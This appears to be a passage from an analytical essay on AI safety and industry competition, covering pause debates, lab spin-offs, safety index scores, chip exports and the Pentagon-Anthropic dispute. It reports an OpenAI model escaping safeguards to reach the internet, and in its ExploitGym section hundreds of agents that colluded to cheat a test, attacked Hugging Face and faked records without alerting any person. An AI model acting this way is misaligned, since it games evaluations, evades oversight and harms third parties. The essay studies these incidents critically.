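Several rivals quickly voiced support. Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to AI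 developers, so slower AI development could reduce its sales.

OpenAI delayed training again in September. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it held back its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Unlike the agreement with Amodei's essay, the delay held up work, but OpenAI was again reacting to its own failure.

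On November 30 Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which had no such trigger. The company had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The postponement would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

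Anthropic adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models.

### How much the delays cost

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favors a much longer slowdown, has estimated the effect of both measures, and Lifland (2026) gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

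| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These figures assume the waiting period applies throughout the rapid acceleration. The six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

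A six-week pause can delay Anthropic by only a few days because its other research continues in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans without knowing its original schedule.

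If the estimate is about right, the delay gives the public little extra time and probably shortens Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks. Anthropic also shares in the benefit, because better security against model theft protects one of its most valuable assets as well as the public. The decision is therefore less altruistic than it first appears.

The waiting period may be the better measure of how competition affects safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It may just want to try the idea on a small scale, but the gap is what we'd expect if a company accepts more restraint when its rivals face the same rule.

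### What binds and what is proposed

The discussion of pacing mixes completed actions, voluntary promises and proposals that would need a law or a treaty.

| Measure | What developers had done by early December | What they were proposing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them, and Altman had said OpenAI would follow | A law requiring them at all leading developers |
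| Slower training | OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some training | Government power to block dangerous training or releases |
| Waiting period before a model helps to improve its successors | Anthropic had adopted 14 days as an experiment | A legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence | Nothing yet | Shared limits, suggested by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president |
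| International pacing | Nothing that limits training | Tools for verification, and coordination with China |

Rivals don't have to match anything in the middle column. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change it, including by relaxing their own rules, if they publish the new version with their reasons.

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI and co-founded a non-profit that develops AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good start but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of improvised decisions. Verification would also change developers' incentives, because a developer that can't see whether its rivals have slowed down must allow for the possibility that they haven't.

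### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful developer can improve the whole industry even without binding rules. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push other companies to adopt it. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of such a practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

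Recruits might reward kinds of safety that users ignore. A researcher may refuse to work on a system that could help a stranger make a weapon, even if its users wouldn't care. Skilled researchers are also scarce, so their preferences influence a developer more than those of the same number of users would.

If a safety practice helps Anthropic grow faster by bringing it better staff, the practice spreads through selection between developers. But Amodei is mainly describing the next step, when a rival copies the practice to stop losing candidates. Such imitation between groups counts as transmission in the Price equation, even though competition for staff caused it.

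Once every developer has copied a practice, recruits no longer have a reason to prefer one developer because of it, and the pressure that led developers to copy it disappears. A cheap practice can last anyway, but each developer would save money by quietly weakening an expensive one. Imitation should therefore work best for practices that are cheap and easy for recruits to see.

The available cases roughly fit this pattern. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Altman endorsed embedded evaluators within days. Anthropic moved away from the promise to pause, the most demanding part of its policy, saying it couldn't slow down alone, which suggests that rivals hadn't copied that promise. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique of the company, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably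 improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

None of this shows that recruits were the cause. Developers may adopt similar rules because they face the same dangers, journalists and regulators. In August, OpenAI announced a training pause before Anthropic did, reversing the earlier order, and both were reacting to incidents involving their own models.

A proper test would need records of when each developer adopted each practice, whether it kept the practice after the recruiting advantage disappeared, and why candidates accepted or refused job offers. If Amodei is right, the companies that lose the most candidates over a practice should adopt it soonest, and practices that recruits can't see should spread more slowly than visible ones of similar cost. Anthropic presumably has much of the information about its own recruits, but its rivals would have to supply the rest.

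Amodei acknowledges that a leading company is better able to get others to improve, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces rivals to race towards it too, and notes that Amodei admits a company can still influence others from second place. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

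The race to the top is also Anthropic's own account of its influence, and the company profits if people believe it. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. On this view, the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them if they got in its way. The law requires banks to have government supervisors on their premises, whereas evaluators would be at Anthropic by invitation. They would also have to resist offers of much better-paid jobs from the company they were checking. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

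The point about revision is strong, given the history of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The claim that all the proposals benefit Anthropic is harder to maintain because the company delayed a model after Karpf wrote. Anthropic had not postponed its planned share sale, which Karpf also cited as a sign that Amodei wasn't worried enough. OpenAI did hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News.

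### The dispute over unilateral pauses

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. But Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Some people worried about AI think a company should stop before reaching that point.

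In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized the view that a company worried about AI must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The definition, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also covers the views that worried employees should quit and that worried countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

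Alexander prefers a global pause, called Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen and argues that people should also prepare for Plan C, in which the race continues and the most careful companies try to make AI safe under pressure. Those companies would lose their chance to do so if they stopped now. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) similarly argues that companies need a lead to take safety measures that put them at a competitive disadvantage, and predicts that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and take more risks.

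The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander of attacking the weakest kind of pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop its frontier training and resume if other developers don't follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. Alexander had earlier made a related complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter of a mutual pause grows exasperated with an opponent who keeps answering as if the pause were unilateral.

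The value of a pause depends on whether rivals also pause. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated Anthropic's position with an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI first, compared with 60 percent if anyone else does. Suppose the chance would be 95 percent if everyone paused. A developer would then improve the odds by stopping for good only if there were more than a 57 percent chance that its rivals would follow.

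Now suppose the developer will resume if its rivals don't follow, and that the lost time reduces its chance of success from 80 to 78 percent. The pause is then worthwhile if rivals are more than 12 percent likely to follow. If the lost time reduces the chance of success to 70 percent instead, the threshold rises to 40 percent. So the case for a conditional pause depends on how much the delay would hurt the developer's chance of success, as well as on how likely its rivals are to join.

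During a conditional pause, rivals might keep training and wait for it to end. Irving also points out that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing. Embedded evaluators could make that evidence clearer if they were allowed to confirm that training had stopped.

The same idea can apply to countries. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

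Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that preparing for Plan C matters, because a global pause may never come. But Mowshowitz doubts that calls to stop development harm Plan C as much as Alexander fears, and expects reasonable calls to help both plans. Public resignations, for example, raise the alarm. Mowshowitz also thinks a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

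Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. Under this plan, the careful companies widen their lead, pause together when AI becomes truly dangerous, and release a safe system just before less careful companies catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that this amounts to the same plan as open calls for American dominance, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get there first. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would still have good results if everyone did the same.

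Alexander replied that a country under attack shouldn't surrender merely because war is evil, and that no country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and answers with other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace doubts that anyone would want to reward the citizens.

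In Alexander's examples, victory by the better side would be fairly safe, while in Pace's, both sides are endangering everyone. Someone who shares Pace's view might put the careful developer's chance of success in the numerical example at 65 percent instead of 80. Stopping for good would then be worthwhile even with only a 14 percent chance that rivals would follow. Others might say that a company must not take such a risk whatever its rivals do.

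For everyone else, the main empirical question is whether rivals would follow a developer that paused or take the customers it lost. The events of 2026 provide little evidence on this. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the summer, but each had its own incidents to deal with. Altman and Brockman published a proposal for shared limits hours after Anthropic announced its November delay, but the proposal was not itself a pause. Five days later, it was too early to know what OpenAI or anyone else would do.

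Customers couldn't have responded yet either, because they will notice a delay in pretraining only when the finished model arrives later than a rival's, which may take months. To measure the effect, researchers would need each leading developer's training schedule from before November 30, any changes it made afterwards, and monthly figures for customers who switched. The developers have the schedules but also have strong commercial reasons to keep them secret.

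## Founding histories: labs that split off over safety

Employees who think their company is careless can leave and found their own lab, as Anthropic's founders did, rather than wait for the company to pause. Founding a lab this way is the closest thing AI developers have to reproduction.

Splits over safety amount to natural selection only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions. Labs must differ in how much they care about safety, that difference must affect how many new labs their former staff start, and the new labs must resemble the old ones in this respect. A lab's fitness in this sense is the number of new labs its former staff start, not the number of customers it has.

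### What the founders said

OpenAI began in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. That May, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In later messages, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement", and Musk feared that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would win. OpenAI has also published Altman's plan for a bylaw that would require the board to approve releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

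Google was only partly OpenAI's parent. Ilya Sutskever left Google to join, but Altman and Musk came from other businesses.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei started the company in 2021 with five others, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Dario Amodei's explanations mix safety with distrust, and the two motives are hard to separate because part of what he distrusted was how OpenAI's leaders handled safety. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he said he had lost faith in the sincerity of the leaders who made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, and that technical disagreement wasn't the cause of the split. In June 2026 he again cited both a different vision and a lack of trust, according to Business Today (2026). These explanations give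 only Anthropic's side.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. He has accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission, but Altman described Musk's lawsuit as a matter of business competition, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, left OpenAI in May 2024, and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later, promising to protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. When he left OpenAI, however, he said he was confident that it would build safe AI, so his public statements don't establish that he left over a safety dispute.

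Since then, the organizations most clearly founded for safety reasons have been research nonprofits that did not split from a developer. Yoshua Bengio, an academic and deep learning pioneer, started LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, has a similar aim.

Anthropic also has a commercial spin-off. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left in December 2025 and founded Mirendil, which raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation before it had a product (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). It plans to sell AI that designs experiments and trains further models. Amodei wants legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, so Mirendil looks like the opposite of Anthropic on this point. But Mirendil's founders had spent barely a year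 at Anthropic and may have absorbed few of its habits.

### The economics of walking out

Spin-offs are common in other industries. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, report that spin-offs make up a fifth or more of new firms in many innovative industries and consistently outperform other start-ups. In 1957, eight employees of an earlier firm founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which went on to produce 24 spin-offs, including Intel and AMD. In 1904, the carmaker Ransom Olds lost his position at Olds Motor Works after clashing with its financiers, partly over whether to improve manufacturing to reduce defects. He then founded a rival company.

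From such cases, Klepper and Thompson concluded that disagreement among a firm's leading people often causes a spin-off. In their model, a firm chooses a strategy, x, without knowing the best one, θ. Its value is

*A − (x − θ)²*

where A is the value of a perfect choice. Each manager has different evidence about θ, and the firm adopts a weighted average of their opinions. A manager leaves when

*(manager's preferred strategy − firm's strategy)² ≥ cost of founding a firm*

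Suppose a lab is deciding how many months to test its models. One manager wants 7 and everyone else wants 2. If her opinion has a weight of 40 percent, the lab tests for 4 months, and the squared difference from her choice is 9. She would leave to found a company only if that figure exceeded 12, so she stays. Then a new chief executive reduces her weight to 20 percent. Testing drops to 3 months, the squared difference rises to 16, and she leaves.

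This fits the finding that spin-offs become more frequent when a firm gets a new chief executive or owner. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law, firms also produced spin-offs at a rising rate until they were about 14 years old. If AI follows the same pattern, OpenAI, which turns 11 this month, may produce more spin-offs.

In the model, managers who share their evidence normally end up agreeing. A split occurs only if one of them has better information and the others don't recognize it. The departing manager therefore tends to be right, and the new firm tends to do well. But the model assumes that both sides want to maximize the firm's value, while a dispute over AI safety may be about how much risk a company should impose on strangers. The person who leaves could be right about that and still found a less profitable company.

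The model also counts against the idea that safer labs produce more spin-offs. A lab whose staff all agreed about safety would produce no spin-offs over the issue. The labs with many spin-offs are those where people disagree, and in most of the industries studied they are also the more successful ones, but a lab can be divided or successful without being cautious.

Some founders leave their employer to preserve a practice rather than introduce one. *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) points to many spin-offs whose founders wanted to continue an old idea their employer was abandoning. If a lab drops a safety rule, employees who support the rule might likewise leave to start a lab that keeps it. The rule would then survive at the new lab, but the old lab would lose the people most likely to restore it.

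### A split in a lab of 100 people

In a hypothetical lab of 100 people, 40 put safety first. If ten of those 40 leave to found a new lab, the share who put safety first stays at 40 percent across both labs, but it falls to 33 percent (30 of 90) at the original lab and is 100 percent at the new one.

Before the split there was only one lab, so assortment (F) was zero. After the split, the variance between labs is 0.9 × 0.067² + 0.1 × 0.6², or 0.04. The total variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so F is 0.04/0.24, or 1/6.

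Suppose staff numbers grow by the same rule as the use of developers A and B, with b = 1 and c = 0.2. The benefit b could come from recruits who like a careful lab, and the cost c from promotions that go to people who ship products faster.

| | Parent | New lab | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff after the split | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Of whom safety-first | 30 (33%) | 10 (100%) | 40 (40%) |
| Staff one period later | 96 | 16 | 112 |
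| Of whom safety-first | 28 (29%) | 16 (100%) | 44 (39%) |

The share of people who put safety first still declines, because b × F (0.167) is less than c (0.2). It would have grown if c had been below 0.167. Without the split, the share would have fallen much faster, to 36 percent (40 of the 112 people).

By the end of the first period, the new lab has grown to employ a seventh of all staff, which raises F to about 0.26. Because F now exceeds c, the overall share rises in the second period to 40.5 percent, slightly more than at the start.

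This recovery requires every recruit to the new lab to put safety first. If only two of its six recruits in the first period do, the total is 40 out of 112, the same as if nobody had left. This dilution counts as transmission in the Price equation.

### Do the new labs stay safer?

The best public record for checking this is a series of report cards from the Future of Life Institute. Its experts grade developers from 0 (F) to 4 (A), using published material and the companies' answers to a survey. The first edition was the *AI Safety Index 2024*, and later ones followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

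| Edition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.55 | 1.32 | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| July 2025 | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.64 | 1.23 |
| December 2025 | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.67 | 1.17 |
| July 2026 | 2.01 | 2.28 | 2.66 | 0.65 |

Anthropic, which split off from OpenAI partly over safety, has ranked first every time and was still ahead of OpenAI five years after the split. xAI also has a founder from OpenAI, but it received an F in 2026. Mistral, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, came last with 0.33. A lab's score is therefore a poor predictor of the scores of labs founded by its former members.

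The new lab may still inherit something from its founders, who bring their own convictions rather than the average opinion of their former colleagues. The ten people in the example were selected for disagreeing with the rest. A proper test would compare Anthropic's practices in 2021 with its practices now, but the index began only in 2024, when the company was already large.

In other industries, better firms usually have better spin-offs, though the laser industry is an exception. Klepper and Thompson's model shows that this pattern can occur even if the founders learned nothing from their employer, because a talented person can improve the parent firm and then the new one. Similarly, OpenAI's early safety work may have owed a lot to people who later left for Anthropic.

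Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.81 points in 2024 to 0.38 in 2026, mostly because OpenAI's score rose. The index's indicators have changed, and a company can gain points by publishing more, so some of the narrowing may reflect changes in disclosure. Over the same period, Anthropic's lead over xAI grew from 1.38 points to 2.01.

A lab's score can also stay steady while its commitments weaken. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military uses. Google DeepMind and Meta did not split off over safety, so industry-wide pressure is a likelier explanation than something peculiar to spin-offs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that these commitments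 began to weaken before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

Some changes in a lab's policy are consistent with what its founders intended. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that releasing AI openly, as OpenAI then planned to do, could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. At least one founder had therefore expected OpenAI to stop publishing its most capable models, as it later did. Its move towards selling shares to the public is harder to reconcile with its founding announcement, which described a nonprofit with no obligation to make a financial return.

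### What makes labs alike again

Staff who change jobs can quickly undo the variation a split creates. Suppose three people from the new lab swap places with three from the parent just after the split. On average, one of the three who arrive at the new lab puts safety first. The share of staff who put safety first falls to 80 percent at the new lab and rises to about 36 percent at the parent. F drops from 0.167 to 0.074, so three exchanges remove more than half of the variation between the labs.

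The swap has this effect because the people who move don't choose labs that suit them. If safety-minded people gather at the careful lab, movement increases F. OpenAI's early recruitment partly worked this way. It first offered its founding team $175,000 a year, although one member had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. People who accept such a pay cut presumably care about the mission or expect to benefit from it later.

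Figures on moves between AI labs are scarce. Startups.RIP's *Where YC Founders Went Next* lists 105 founders of Y Combinator companies who have connections to OpenAI (70) or Anthropic (35) as of July 2026. Founders can add themselves to the list, so it isn't a proper sample. It shows that the two companies draw on the same pool of recruits, but not how many people have moved from one to the other or whether safety-minded staff moved more often. Measuring these moves would require employment histories for each lab's research staff, ideally with a record of who worked on safety.

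Labs also become more alike by copying one another, which can help or hurt safety. If OpenAI's higher score reflects practices it took from Anthropic, the two companies became more alike because the less careful one improved. The weaker pause pledges also made labs more alike, but by lowering standards.

Shared investors might have a similar effect. Anthropic had raised money from Google, a direct competitor, by 2023, and the chip maker Nvidia invested in Mirendil. An investor with stakes in several labs may gain from a slower race between them, or may press all of them to grow faster. Public information about the deals doesn't show which is the case. Evidence from older industries suggests that control matters more than investment. Fairchild's backer used its right to buy the company, and friction with this distant owner later contributed to the departures that created National Semiconductor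 and Intel. If the founders of a safety-minded lab sell control to pay for computing power, they could end up back in the position they left.

### Leaving the industry

Some people who resign over safety don't found new labs. Jacob Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic when he quit the industry in September 2026. He accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left and argued that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants.

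In October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter asking everyone who puts safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company or country must win the race before a less responsible rival does, saying that none of them is ready to build the AI safely. The letter is also a job advertisement for LawZero, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

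Bengio grants that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the dilemma of former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them. Coxon saw something closer to fatalism in those who stayed, who he says had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

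If the ten people leave the 100-person lab and quit the industry instead of founding a new lab, the safety-first share of people working at developers falls from 40 to 33 percent, and F remains zero because there is still only one lab. Measured by who works at developers, leaving the industry is worse than either staying or founding a competitor.

But people who leave can still change labs' incentives to be careful. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, hoping that outside checks would do this. In terms of the rule, that would mean raising b, the growth a lab gains from being safe, or lowering c. A higher b helps only if F is above zero, so evaluators can steer customers and recruits towards safer labs only while labs still differ in safety. Tighter regulation doesn't have that limitation, because it can require the same improvement from every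 lab.

Resignations may also affect those who remain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, which had not happened after earlier resignations. A headcount would not capture this effect, or any chilling effect if managers became reluctant to hire people who might resign publicly.

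### One more competitor

A new lab also adds a competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team to the two-team example would raise the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. To bring the risk back to 50 percent, enmity (how much a team minds a rival's success) would have to fall by a third in all three teams. A safety-minded founder might care less about winning, but that alone wouldn't reduce the other two teams' enmity.

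OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, but they began by competing with it for the same researchers. Just before the public launch, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was going to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk called for a "high sense of urgency" and told co-founder Greg Brockman to offer more, saying that OpenAI would either get the best people or lose to DeepMind.

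Amodei maintains that Anthropic's existence makes AI less risky. Klepper and Thompson's model can't help settle whether he is right, because it leaves out competition between a spin-off and its parent. In the 100-person example, the safety-first share is 3.6 percentage points higher after one period than it would have been without the split. If the added competition led both labs to cut that share by more than 3.6 points, the share would have been higher without the new lab.

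For Anthropic, the comparison depends on what OpenAI would have done if the Amodeis and their colleagues had stayed. They might have slowed its releases, or kept losing the arguments that led them to leave.

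## When a group's success harms the larger group: agent teams, companies and countries

A group's success can be good for everyone else, as people who start a safer lab hope, but it can also come at the expense of the larger group it belongs to. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI test helped one another cheat and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the attempt. A company can harm its country in a similar way, and a country can harm the rest of the world.

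### Agents that cheated together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and meant each to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices.

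The agents divided up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents passed on their notes when their time was running out. They made rules for holding or vetoing risky actions, and later signed messages to prevent impersonation. Agents often followed these rules sensibly, but one announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

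The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring program to reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The table shows why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour.

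| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

(Most agents had several reasons. An AI model classified them from the agents' written reasoning, and METR did not check the results in detail.)

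### How much the agents sacrificed

Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members were "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". Several agents did run experiments that could crash their own runs or ruin their own tasks, to send others information that they could never use themselves. One agreed to end its run for an experiment when others urged it to, although it had a very large budget left. METR looked for free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task and leaving the general research to others, and noticed little of it.

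Most of these sacrifices were small, though. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had almost used up their budgets. Many volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their scores by seeing an answer they shouldn't have. Even the agent with the large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, but gave in when a third agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version shortly before submitting, because the danger to its score outweighed what the others would learn.

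"Fanatically devoted" is therefore too strong, because the group needed recruiters and only about a fifth of the agents in the table joined to help others. The evidence fits a group of agents that shared an interest in cheating, were generally inclined to help, and would sometimes give up a small chance of success for a larger benefit to the rest. For example, if a volunteer gives up a 5 percent chance of passing and raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, the group can expect almost three more passes.

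This evidence may make the attackers look better organized or better intentioned than they were. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5 percent of the attackers had run on that same model. (The rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.) The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

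None of this was selection, because no agent left more successors by cooperating. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and a researcher told METR that their training had included collaboration in certain cases, which may explain why they cooperated. But later training could select for such behaviour. If a developer trained a model on the scores from a test like this one, and the agents had found a way to cheat, the training would strengthen whatever had led to the cheating, including cooperation. It would probably weaken self-sacrifice, because the volunteers' own runs would have failed.

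The cooperation harmed OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. A developer learns little about what its agents can do from a test they can cheat on, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contained faked entries, though all those found were small trials. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, while another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking. Agents with doubts tended to consult the other agents. One asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea after another agent objected. At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

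*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that making models behave well one at a time isn't enough once agents collaborate. The incident supports this because the agents treated one another's approval as a substitute for OpenAI's. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that before this incident, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had turned a German programmers' wiki into a place to trade answers, leaving about 18,000 posts, and that researchers later found at least 10 more websites used in similar ways.

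### Selling chips to a rival

The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 because the chips could strengthen China's military. If the government is right, Nvidia gets the revenue when it sells such a chip to a Chinese company, while the whole United States bears the added risk.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers there if the government received 25 percent.

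Refusing a licence removes the company's gain from a sale, but taking a quarter of the revenue leaves the company with most of it and gives the government a financial reason to want more sales. The company's interests still conflict with the country's unless the payment is high enough to stop the sales that do more harm than good. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that there is little conflict because sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His argument could hold for some chips and not others, because a buyer can use a powerful chip to train a competing model even while depending on the seller.

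The $4.5 billion is a measured loss, but the terms came from bargaining between a government and a few companies. It would be evidence of selection if chipmakers that stayed out of China lost ground to those that sold there. But so few companies make advanced AI chips that this evidence would be weak.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The US government penalized Anthropic for restricting what its customers could do. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk.

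The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so two sets of judges heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results. A California judge provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She wrote that the government could not impose penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A week later, a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

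On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Any developer that updates its models has this ability, so it can't by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

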